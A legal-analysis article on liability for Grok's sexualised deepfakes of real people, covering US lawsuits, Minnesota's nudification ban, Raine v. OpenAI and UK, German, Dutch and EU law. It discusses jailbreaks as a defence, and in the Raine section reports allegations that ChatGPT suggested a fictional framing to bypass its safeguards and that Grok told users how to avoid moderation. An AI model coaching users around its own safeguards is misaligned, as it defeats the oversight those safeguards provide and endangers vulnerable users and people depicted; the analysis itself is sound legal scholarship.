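Ashley St. Clair argues in her complaint against xAI that Section 230 shouldn't protect the company because whatever Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. She sued in a New York state court in January 2026, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately. The Grok images at issue allegedly included some made from photographs of her as a child.

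She also claims that Grok is a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed". Her lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that xAI was "manufacturing" the images. That word supports both parts of her case, since a company that manufactures a picture is not a neutral host and is involved in any defect in its product.

So far the reported rulings have been about procedure:

- In January the New York judge denied her requests for an immediate order against xAI, but told the company to explain why the court shouldn't grant one. The judge also asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026).
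- In April she asked a Texas court to throw out xAI's separate suit against her for breaking its terms, and called that suit "jurisdictional bullying", as Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* records.
- By July the New York court had ordered the transfer of her case to Texas and refused to put it on hold while she asked the Second Circuit, the appeals court above it, to intervene. The judge thought she was unlikely to succeed, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

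None of these rulings decides who created the images. The move matters here because a Texas court doesn't have to follow Roommates.com or Bouck, though it may find them persuasive. A California court may decide the question first. On September 28, a federal judge there refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over Grok's deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

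### Federal crimes

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law. The Justice Department could prosecute a company over CSAM or another federal crime without showing that the company created the content.

Victims can't easily use this exception themselves. In Force v. Facebook (2019), the Second Circuit held that it covers criminal prosecutions but not private lawsuits based on criminal statutes. State prosecutors can't use the exception either, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so they would have to show that the company helped create the images.

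A federal prosecutor would usually have to prove that the company knew what it was doing. If a user disguised a request so well that nobody at the company could have known about the image, a conviction would be difficult. The company would have a weaker defense if it had seen repeated reports and left the feature running. In Bouck, a civil case, Seeborg wouldn't let Meta plead ignorance just because software had reviewed the ads. Goldman thinks the judge skipped the hard question of when a machine "knows" something, and a criminal court would have to consider it more carefully.

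### The duty to remove images

The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims a remedy that doesn't depend on who created the picture. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to run a process for removing intimate images published without consent, including realistic AI fakes. It works as follows:

1. The person shown, or somebody acting for them, sends a signed written request. It must identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that the person did not consent.
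2. The platform removes the image as soon as possible, and at most 48 hours after it receives a valid request.
3. It also makes reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies it knows about.

The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply. X can't refuse a valid request by arguing that a user tricked Grok into making the picture, because the duty doesn't depend on how the picture was made.

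But the duty applies to hosting pictures, not generating them, so X could remove one within an hour and still let Grok make another from the same photograph. A slightly different edit isn't an identical copy, so the victim may need to send another request. The duty also largely doesn't cover pictures that stay in a private chat on the Grok app, since nobody has published them. The process works best against a few images that remain public, and it would have been slow against the New Year wave, when Grok could post a new picture in seconds.

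Franks has a different complaint, which she has raised with the act's sponsors several times. The act makes an exception for people who share images of themselves, and she fears this could protect a man who edits himself into a fake intimate picture of a woman and then publishes it.

Minnesota has tried to regulate generation directly. Its law bans technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture that didn't show one, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. A district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months after it passed to sue. A federal appeals court then temporarily blocked it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

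xAI's free-speech argument could cause it trouble under Section 230. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression and therefore denied it immunity for them. On that reasoning, if xAI says that Grok's pictures are its own protected speech, it can hardly also say that they are information from somebody else. It could avoid the contradiction by defending its users' freedom of speech instead, and courts outside the Third Circuit don't have to follow Anderson.

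## Does misuse by a user excuse the company that built the tool?

Misuse by a user usually doesn't excuse the company if it could have expected the misuse and could reasonably have made it harder. American law does excuse a company when the misuse was too extraordinary to plan for, or when no sensible safeguard would have prevented the harm. These rules apply if Section 230 doesn't give the company immunity, so a company without immunity can still win on the facts. Claims Journal counts more than a dozen lawsuits by individuals over sexualised Grok images. The reported rulings have mostly been procedural, so how the rules apply to Grok is still disputed.

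### A safer design doesn't have to be perfect

In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a product's design makes it dangerous. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Texas, where xAI wants several of the Grok cases heard, has a similar statutory test. The plaintiff must show that a feasible alternative would probably have "prevented or significantly reduced" the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a plaintiff can shift the burden of proof by showing that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

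None of these tests requires a perfect product. Researchers have broken nearly every guardrail they have tested, so a plaintiff can't insist on one that nobody could get past. But a filter that stopped 95% of abusive requests would significantly reduce the risk, and the 5% it missed would be a poor reason to leave it out.

The plaintiff also has to show that the safer design would have prevented her own injury. The company could therefore lose one case and win another over the same missing filter, depending on how sophisticated the user's method was. If a stranger typed a one-line command under a woman's photograph and Grok complied, she can argue that an ordinary safeguard would have protected her, because rival chatbots refused plain requests of this kind from Reuters. If the stranger instead spent a week inventing a jailbreak that would also have worked on the rivals, the company can reply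 that she would have suffered the same harm under any reasonable design.

The restrictions that xAI introduced in January 2026 are an obvious example of a safer design, but a woman whose picture dates from before then can use them only in limited ways in federal court. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence doesn't let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove that the original design was defective, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. She can use the restrictions to show that a safer design was feasible, if xAI disputes that. The rule doesn't cover what other companies were doing, which makes the comparison with rival chatbots more valuable.

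Product liability law may not suit these cases well, though. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the app Character.AI proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. xAI could argue that a complaint about a picture is a complaint about expression. Product liability law also developed around physical injury and property damage, so someone who has suffered humiliation may do better with a claim for negligence or invasion of privacy.

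### Misuse that a company should expect

Under California's standard jury instructions, a maker escapes liability for misuse only if it proves that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. That would be hard to prove when people use a photo editor to undress women in pictures.

The City of Baltimore's complaint mentions two warnings from before X added its edit button. In June 2025, a user got Grok to sexualise a photograph of a Glamour magazine reporter. In August, the complaint says, a reporter for The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift from Grok Imagine without asking for nudity. The second case is more awkward for the company because it is hard to call misuse.

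The company's best precedent may be Robinson v. Reed-Prentice, a 1980 decision by New York's highest court, because a jailbreak seems similar to the safety bypass in that case. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand by reaching through it. There was evidence that the maker knew what the factory was doing. The court still held that the maker wasn't liable, because a manufacturer has no duty to design a product whose safety features nobody can circumvent.

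But the factory altered a machine that the maker had already sold. A user who types a clever prompt doesn't alter Grok, which stays on the company's computers, where the company can quickly change it. In Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986), the same New York court let a claim proceed against the maker of a forklift with a removable safety guard, because a jury could find that the maker had meant people to use the forklift without the guard. A chatbot guardrail that users can get around by avoiding a few words is arguably more like a removable guard than a steel gate.

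Evidence about jailbreaks can therefore help either side.

| Evidence | How a plaintiff could use it | How the company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| People had already published the jailbreak | The company should have expected others to copy it | To show that it was fixing the problem, if it was |
| Grok refused several times and then complied | The company had a warning and left the account open | The user knew that the request was forbidden |
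| The jailbreak also worked on rival chatbots | The whole industry knew of the weakness | A reasonable alternative might have failed too |
| Researchers eventually break nearly every guardrail | The company should have planned for failures by monitoring accounts and removing pictures quickly | Nobody can build a faultless guardrail |

### When the user's wrongdoing breaks the chain

A careless company isn't liable for everything that follows from its carelessness. A court may treat another person's act as a superseding cause, which ends the company's liability, if the act is sufficiently independent and unexpected. Deliberate crimes often qualify, but generally not when the defendant was careless because it failed to guard against that very crime. A landlord who ignores a broken lock on the front door, for example, can't escape liability for a burglary just because someone else committed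 it. Some users of a tool that edits photographs of people will try to degrade the people shown, which is one of the main reasons to put safeguards on it.

The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in Weirum v. RKO General (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. Although the teenagers had done the reckless driving, the court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had encouraged the race.

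Baltimore makes a comparable argument about Musk's bikini picture. Its complaint calls the post marketing for the feature people were abusing, and blames it for the surge that followed. The complaint places about three million sexualised images in the 11 days after the post, which overstates the surge because the count it relies on began two days before the post. Musk also edited a picture of himself, whereas the radio station paid people to hurry. His post makes the abuse easier to foresee, but it is weaker evidence that he encouraged users to target strangers.

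A company would have its strongest causation defence if a user found a new method, hid their purpose well, and got past filters that the company was actively maintaining. The defence would weaken soon after the method became public, because the company should then expect others to copy it.

A user's wrongdoing can also reduce the damages a company owes without excusing the company. In Texas, a jury can assign part of the responsibility to an unidentified criminal, and a defendant who is at most half responsible generally pays only its own share. In California, a negligent company pays only its share of damages for emotional distress, which would probably make up most of the damages in these cases.

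### OpenAI's misuse argument in Raine

Outside social platforms, the nearest parallel is Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that he got past its safeguards by presenting his questions as material for a story, and that ChatGPT had suggested this workaround.

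In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It said its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its protective measures. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. At that stage, OpenAI had only pleaded misuse as a defence and would still have to prove it.

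"Unforeseeable" is probably the hardest part to prove. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If ChatGPT did suggest the fictional framing, the company would also have to explain why it couldn't foresee that a user would follow the suggestion. Virginia similarly alleges that Grok told people how to avoid moderation.

OpenAI can ask a jury to reduce the damages because of Adam Raine's own conduct, since he was both the user and the person harmed. xAI can't make that argument against a woman whose photograph a stranger gave to Grok, because she did nothing to contribute to the harm. But the Grok users in these cases meant to harm or humiliate someone else, and courts are more willing to find a superseding cause in malice than in a teenager's desperation.

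### The class actions in California

The proposed class action filed in the Northern District of California on January 23, 2026 accuses xAI of knowingly profiting from the abuse, according to Bloomberg Government. If the plaintiffs can prove that, the company can hardly claim the misuse was unforeseeable.

A second class action in the same district concerns children. It covers everyone in the United States whose real childhood pictures Grok turned into sexualised images or videos, a group of thousands, according to the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026). By July, five children were named as plaintiffs. They are suing under California law and two federal statutes, and a user's deception could matter more under one of these than the other:

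- Masha's Law lets victims of certain federal child-exploitation crimes sue for damages. Those crimes generally require knowledge, so it could help the company if a user had disguised what the request was for.
- The Trafficking Victims Protection Act also reaches those who benefit from a venture that they "should have known" was breaking the trafficking laws. That wording is closer to foreseeability, although the plaintiffs still have to show that making the images counts as trafficking.

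The manipulation defence might also help xAI argue against treating these lawsuits as class actions. The claims in a class action must share important questions, and the company could say that each user got past the safeguards in a different way, so a court would have to examine the pictures one by one. The plaintiffs' best reply is that every class member's claim concerns the same missing safeguards.

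On September 28, a court refused to pause or transfer a class action by women, so the case continues in California, but the ruling did not decide who is to blame. In July, two families sued xAI in Arkansas over images of their daughters, who are under 15. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

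### Suing over what the company promised

Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon accuse the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards. The companies are responsible for their own advertising and policies no matter who created the pictures, so this kind of claim avoids much of the argument about authorship. In Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies (2024), for example, the Ninth Circuit let users sue an anonymous messaging app for breaking its promise to unmask and ban bullies, but threw out their claim that the app's anonymity was a defective design.

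| | Baltimore | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of filing | March 24, 2026 | November 23, 2026 | November 23, 2026 |
| What it says about the companies' statements | They contradicted what Grok did and left out known risks | They misrepresented the safeguards and their enforcement, and hid risks | They gave misleading assurances and concealed known defects |
| Separate attack on the design | Yes, as an unfair practice | Not as a separate claim | Yes, as an unconscionable practice |
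| Maximum penalty per wilful violation | The complaint gives no figure | $2,500 | $25,000 |

The details of the two states' claims come from Popular AI, which noted in December that both cases were unresolved. The penalties depend on what counts as one violation. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. If Oregon proved ten violations, the maximum penalty would be $250,000, which is very little for SpaceX. A court order to change the product could matter much more.

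Baltimore's evidence varies in quality. In its rules, X promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and its chief executive at the time, Linda Yaccarino, told the US Senate in January 2024 that this could include computer-generated images. But one of the most damaging quotations in the complaint, that Grok's "spicy" mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", comes from a page outside xAI's official website. If an unconnected business published that page, xAI did not make the promise.

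The companies can answer that a rule against something doesn't guarantee it won't happen. That is a reasonable answer for X's rules for its users, but it is less convincing for pictures that the company's own chatbot made and posted. Baltimore argues that the companies themselves were breaking their rules. Maryland's consumer law, which the city's ordinance follows, also doesn't require proof that anybody was misled.

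Jailbreaks mostly help the plaintiffs here. Baltimore says the safeguards announced in January 2026 misled people because users could easily get around them, and it cites users who shared workarounds on Reddit. The easier the safeguards were to get around, the less accurate it was to advertise them as protection. A very difficult jailbreak would be weak evidence that the advertising was misleading, since a reasonable consumer doesn't expect software to be unbreakable.

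These claims have limits. When Oregon and Baltimore challenge the design itself, they return to the question of what a company should have done about its users' misconduct. A company could also avoid a deception claim by admitting that its safeguards were poor, without preventing any of the pictures. And the law protects consumers, while many of the people in the pictures may never have read xAI's policies. Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones describes the case as one for the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" in his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*.

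### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota went further by making the company liable for the picture itself, without proof of a defect, carelessness or a false promise. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on August 1, 2026, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image or video with it, or from doing so on the user's behalf. It also bans advertising such a service.

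Under Minnesota's law, nudifying a picture means adding a realistic "intimate part" of an identifiable person. The state's criminal code defines that term to include the inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so the law could cover many bikini edits that fall outside the federal Take It Down Act. The Minnesota law applies only to claims that arose on or after August 1, so it doesn't cover the pictures from around New Year.

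The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person shown can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

The ban doesn't mention what the company knew or how hard it tried to prevent the picture. An interview on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) described this as "basically strict liability", meaning liability without proof of fault. On that reading, a company can't defend itself by showing that a user tricked its tool. However, the ban's wording leaves a company some room to argue.

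Under the first prohibition, a company must not "allow" a user to nudify an image. xAI could argue that it doesn't allow what it is trying to block. That argument probably wouldn't help with Grok, because the second prohibition, on nudifying an image for a user, doesn't contain the word "allow".

The law also exempts services that require "technical skill" from the user, which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgement in directing, shaping or controlling the output. This exemption seems to be meant for conventional editing software, where the user does most of the work. A company with strong guardrails might claim that its chatbot qualifies too, because only a skilled jailbreaker could get a nude picture out of it. That argument is probably weak, since getting past a filter isn't the same as shaping a picture, and anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is public.

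The $500,000 is a maximum, so a court could presumably impose less on a company that had taken real precautions. Because the law leaves Section 230 intact, a company could still argue that the picture was the user's content.

Good guardrails would still reduce the company's penalties by reducing the number of violations. Suppose that people in Minnesota made 10,000 requests covered by the law in a year. If Grok blocked 99% of them, the company could face penalties of up to $50 million for the other 100. If it blocked 99.9%, the maximum would fall to $5 million. The company would still be liable for the ten pictures that got through, even if users had been clever in evading the guardrails.

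### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI filed its First Amendment challenge on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Its main complaint about fairness is that the law has "no safe harbor", which would protect a company that had taken specified precautions. The company said this left it "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's editing features, in a filing quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). It also objects that the definition of an intimate part covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public, as Fortune reported.

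Some people who do not want to defend the pictures also support these objections. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) backed an early version of the bill in February, but the group opposed the final one. It now argues that the First Amendment protects the creation of such technology, and that people harmed by the pictures should have remedies similar to those for defamation. Such remedies would normally require some proof of fault, so a company that took reasonable care would have a defence.

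Mike Masnick of Techdirt points out that the nudification law has no exception for consent and could apply to someone who edits a picture of themselves. He thinks the legislature ignored guidance from the state's supreme court, which in 2020 upheld a law against sharing intimate images. That law applied only to people who shared the images intentionally and knew, or should have known, that the person shown hadn't consented. The nudification law has neither condition.

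The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers in its brief that the free speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not to xAI. It also says that because xAI is challenging the whole law, the company must show that the unconstitutional uses outweigh the legitimate ones. Finally, it argues that any financial harm is small because xAI can adjust its tool. The first argument could backfire, because if the pictures are the users' speech, xAI has a better case that they are also the users' content under Section 230.

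On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, and noted that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. But he called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later, according to *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) from MPR News.

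*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then, and that the judge took the changes into account. The changes suggest that the company could comply when it faced a large enough penalty. They may also support its free speech complaint, if the restrictions stopped people from making lawful edits.

xAI appealed. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on September 9. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, did suspend it. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is impossible to tell whether the judges were troubled by the lack of a safe harbour,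 the breadth of the ban or something else.

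## How do courts and regulators outside the United States divide responsibility?

Most courts and regulators outside the United States expect the company to prepare for misuse and treat punishing the user as a separate matter. Courts in Germany and the Netherlands have held operators responsible for what their chatbots produced, and regulators in the EU and Britain have been investigating whether X did enough to control the risks of Grok. None of the rulings depended on a user having worked hard to get past a guardrail, so courts haven't yet tested the strongest version of the defence that a user manipulated the chatbot.

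### Asato v. SpaceXSI

Jess Asato filed her claim at the High Court in London on June 3, 2026. In January, after she publicly criticized Musk and Grok, users prompted Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini and a video of her being drugged. Other people then shared the images on X and used them to make more, according to *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

She is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Her lawyers argue that users could get such images only because of the way the company designed and trained Grok. On that view, the company was at fault before anyone typed a prompt, and it makes little difference that the users meant to degrade her.

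*UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the MP asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok making manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she isn't entitled to one. If the order required the company to block every attempt, it probably couldn't comply. A filter for one person would also have to recognise her face, which means processing sensitive data about her, though she could consent to that.

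One argument in SpaceXSI's written defence of October 29 is that reasonable viewers would find the remaining images fictitious and "implausible". This argument would apply no matter who wrote the prompt. If it is right, the company could have made the same pictures on its own initiative without invading her privacy.

In McKennitt v. Ash (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that privacy law can protect private information whether it is true or false, which partly helps Asato. SpaceXSI can reply that a viewer who knows a picture is fake learns nothing about her, true or false, but a sexualised picture can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it.

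The company's data protection argument, that it didn't determine what users' prompts contained, is closer to the manipulation defence. Data protection duties fall mainly on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and the company presumably means that the users decided this. According to Claims Journal, Asato replies that SpaceXSI claims to be a "neutral bystander" while admitting that it rewrote requests, built the model, took images from across the internet and published the results from its own account. If she has described the admissions fairly, the company decided much of the "how" and could be a controller alongside the users, since the law allows more than one.

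The EU's highest court took a strict view of website operators' responsibility in Russmedia, in December 2025. An unknown person had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian website that used a woman's name, photographs and telephone number to offer sexual services. The court held that the website's operator was also a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. The operator should have identified advertisements containing such sensitive data before publication and checked that the person posting them was the person shown, or had that person's consent. It couldn't rely on the EU's liability exemption for hosts to avoid those duties. British courts don't have to follow the decision, but they may take it into account. SpaceXSI is in a weaker position than Russmedia, which had only hosted an advertisement that somebody else wrote.

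An English judge has also rejected the argument that users are responsible for a generator's output. In Getty Images v. Stability AI (November 2025), an image model had reproduced Getty's watermarks on some of its pictures. Stability argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible. The judge disagreed because the company controlled the training and could have filtered out watermarked pictures. However, this was a trade mark case, and users rarely want a watermark, whereas Asato's abusers got roughly what they asked for.

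### What the German and Dutch courts held

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model that memorised the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal.

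A company could argue that an elaborate jailbreak should lead to a different result, because the court emphasized that the prompts were simple. This argument would not help much with Grok's New Year images, since most of the known requests were one-line commands. The comparison is imperfect because the lyrics were already in the model, whereas a Grok user had to supply or choose a photograph of the victim.

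In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order forbidding xAI to repeat a false claim that Grok had made on X. Grok had said that Campact, a German campaign group, was funded with taxpayers' money. The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it on the Grok account.

Under that reasoning, the operator of an integrated chatbot adopts whatever its account posts, so a user's trick doesn't change who published the result, although it might affect damages. The order came from a summary procedure, and Campact didn't have to show that xAI was careless. A court might hesitate to apply the same rule to a post that a user had obviously forced, such as by making the bot repeat an insult word for word.

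Of the three cases, the Dutch one raises the manipulation defence most directly. Offlimits, an organisation that works against online abuse, asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order over images in which Grok undressed people. xAI's lawyers argued that nobody could guarantee there would be no abuse, and that the company shouldn't be penalised for what malicious users did. But Offlimits had made a nude video of a real person shortly before the hearing, which cast doubt on the safeguards xAI said it had introduced.

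On March 26, 2026, the court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual images in which people in the Netherlands are digitally undressed without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 per day of non-compliance. xAI could choose how to comply but had to achieve the result, which is a stricter requirement than taking reasonable care. However, the order was provisional, and the demonstration made it easy for the judge to doubt xAI's precautions. The order doesn't settle what should happen if one person gets past a well-maintained filter.

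### Misuse as a risk under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely avoids the question of authorship. A very large online platform (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must look for serious risks that its service creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These systemic risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to children, and gender-based violence. The platform must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

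The duty covers risks from how people use the service as well as from its design. Article 34 specifically requires platforms to consider "intentional manipulation of their service". A platform accused of ignoring this risk therefore can't defend itself by proving that users manipulated the service. It can argue that it assessed the risk properly and took reasonable measures, but that the manipulation succeeded anyway.

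The European Commission has been investigating X over Grok since January 2026. It is examining the spread of illegal content, such as manipulated sexual images, and whether X carried out and submitted a risk assessment before introducing Grok's features. The largest possible fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so the reports should have covered it. X could dispute that, because Grok exists in three variants and a different company develops it. But it would be odd if a platform could avoid assessing its own chatbot by putting the developer in a separate company.

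One of X's reports also called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" and then rated its spread as a low risk. X may have meant that its controls reduced a high risk to a low one. That argument was reasonable for ordinary uploads, which companies can match against databases of known images, but a new picture from Grok isn't in any database. Having called the area adversarial, X would also find it hard to argue later that nobody could have expected users to attack the safeguards.

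The Commission had not announced a final decision by December 3, when Vergnolle described the investigation as a test still to be passed. She adds that the American government is pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly. Lacsina notes in *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable* that X had already been fined about $140 million under the act, but that fine concerned matters such as its blue ticks and advertising records.

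The DSA has gaps, even if the Commission wins. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the law suits a chatbot inside a large platform much better than a separate nudifier app, which may fall outside it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. The sites hosted manipulated pictures of only eight of them. The others mostly appeared on pages that linked to nudifying tools, or in search results left over from removed pages. Most of the harm is on small sites, according to Shultz and colleagues, while the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. The DSA also sets no fixed deadline for removing a picture.

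### Ofcom and the law in Britain

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026, under the Online Safety Act. The act requires social networks to assess the risk that users will see illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

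When the BBC asked X about the investigation, X referred it to a warning from early January that covered only the action X would take against users. Ofcom is investigating what X did to protect its users in Britain, so X could have broken the act even if it bans every offender.

In February, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain circumstances, such as when users can share the output with each other on the service. Ofcom's rules could therefore protect a woman if someone used Grok on X to undress her in a picture, but not if he used the standalone app and emailed the picture to his friends. That month, the government announced plans to bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content.

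British law also holds users responsible. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one. A request counts even if no picture results, so someone who tags Grok to ask for such an image and gets a refusal can be guilty, although there is no output to blame the company for. If Grok complies, X still has its duties under the Online Safety Act. For images of adults, the new offense fits tagged requests much better than the American Take It Down Act, which punishes publication.

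Shultz and colleagues report that new British rules require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. On September 9, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

On October 14, nine months after opening its Grok investigation, Ofcom (2026) gave an update on it and news of X's first quarterly report on hate and terror content. The press concentrated on the hate content. For example, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removed it, although X had become faster. These announcements give no sign of a fine over Grok.

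### The EU's ban on nudifying systems

The EU has answered part of the question by amending the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material or CSAM. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban has applied since December 2 (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)), too late for the images of the previous winter.

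The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the scope of the ban in recital 12, part of an introduction that courts use to interpret the law. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

1. The system is intended to make the prohibited material.
2. Making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

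The second case is the relevant one for a general chatbot, and reasonable safeguards are a defence to it. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable misuse, including workarounds that don't need "significant technical modification" of the system. If users still get around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures.

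The law thus allows a company to use a version of the manipulation defence, but only under certain conditions. Rewording a request involves no technical modification, so a provider has to expect users to do it. The table applies the recital to a few situations. Its answers are predictions because no court has interpreted the ban.

| What happens after December 2, 2026 | Would the provider break the ban? |
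|---|---|
| Plain requests for nude pictures of real people regularly succeed | Almost certainly |
| A new and difficult jailbreak works, and the provider soon blocks it | Probably not |
| The same jailbreak is public and still works weeks later | Probably, if a reasonable fix was available |
| Someone downloads an open model and retrains it to remove the safeguards | Probably not, if the original safeguards were adequate |
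| Grok puts a clothed woman in an ordinary bikini | No, because the picture shows no exposed intimate parts |

The ban covers only realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity (last row), so it misses much of what people did with Grok at New Year. It probably would not cover most of the pictures in the Reuters re-test either. Minnesota's ban covers more of the body and does not include the defence of reasonable safeguards.

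The EU's realism test is stricter than SpaceXSI's defence in London would suggest. The person's face, voice or body must seem credible, but the scene doesn't have to. A realistic nude of a politician on the moon would still fall under the ban. An operator couldn't escape it just by arguing that viewers would find the situation implausible.

In its April demands, the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued for limiting liability to systems without adequate safeguards, worrying that a broader ban would hurt open-source developers and legitimate uses. That concern is fair, because a developer who has released a model for download can't fix every copy. The drawback is that people will disagree about what counts as "adequate". Rival chatbots that refuse the same request would be good evidence of the state of the art, but if the whole industry lowered its standards, the legal standard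 might fall too.

The ban also applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority. They may not use a system to make the prohibited material, even by getting around the safeguards of a lawful one. But the definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a man who uses AI to make a fake nude of a colleague for fun is generally not a deployer. National criminal law governs his responsibility. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce and publish sexual deepfakes without consent, at least where serious harm is likely, but gives them until June 2027 to do so.

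A company that breaks the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed a new prohibition when it had yet to enforce the DSA against X. The two laws overlap for Grok on X, but the ban also covers nudifier apps and the standalone Grok service, whether or not they are part of a very large platform.

### The new Product Liability Directive

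Fines go to the authorities, so people who have been harmed must bring their own claims for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

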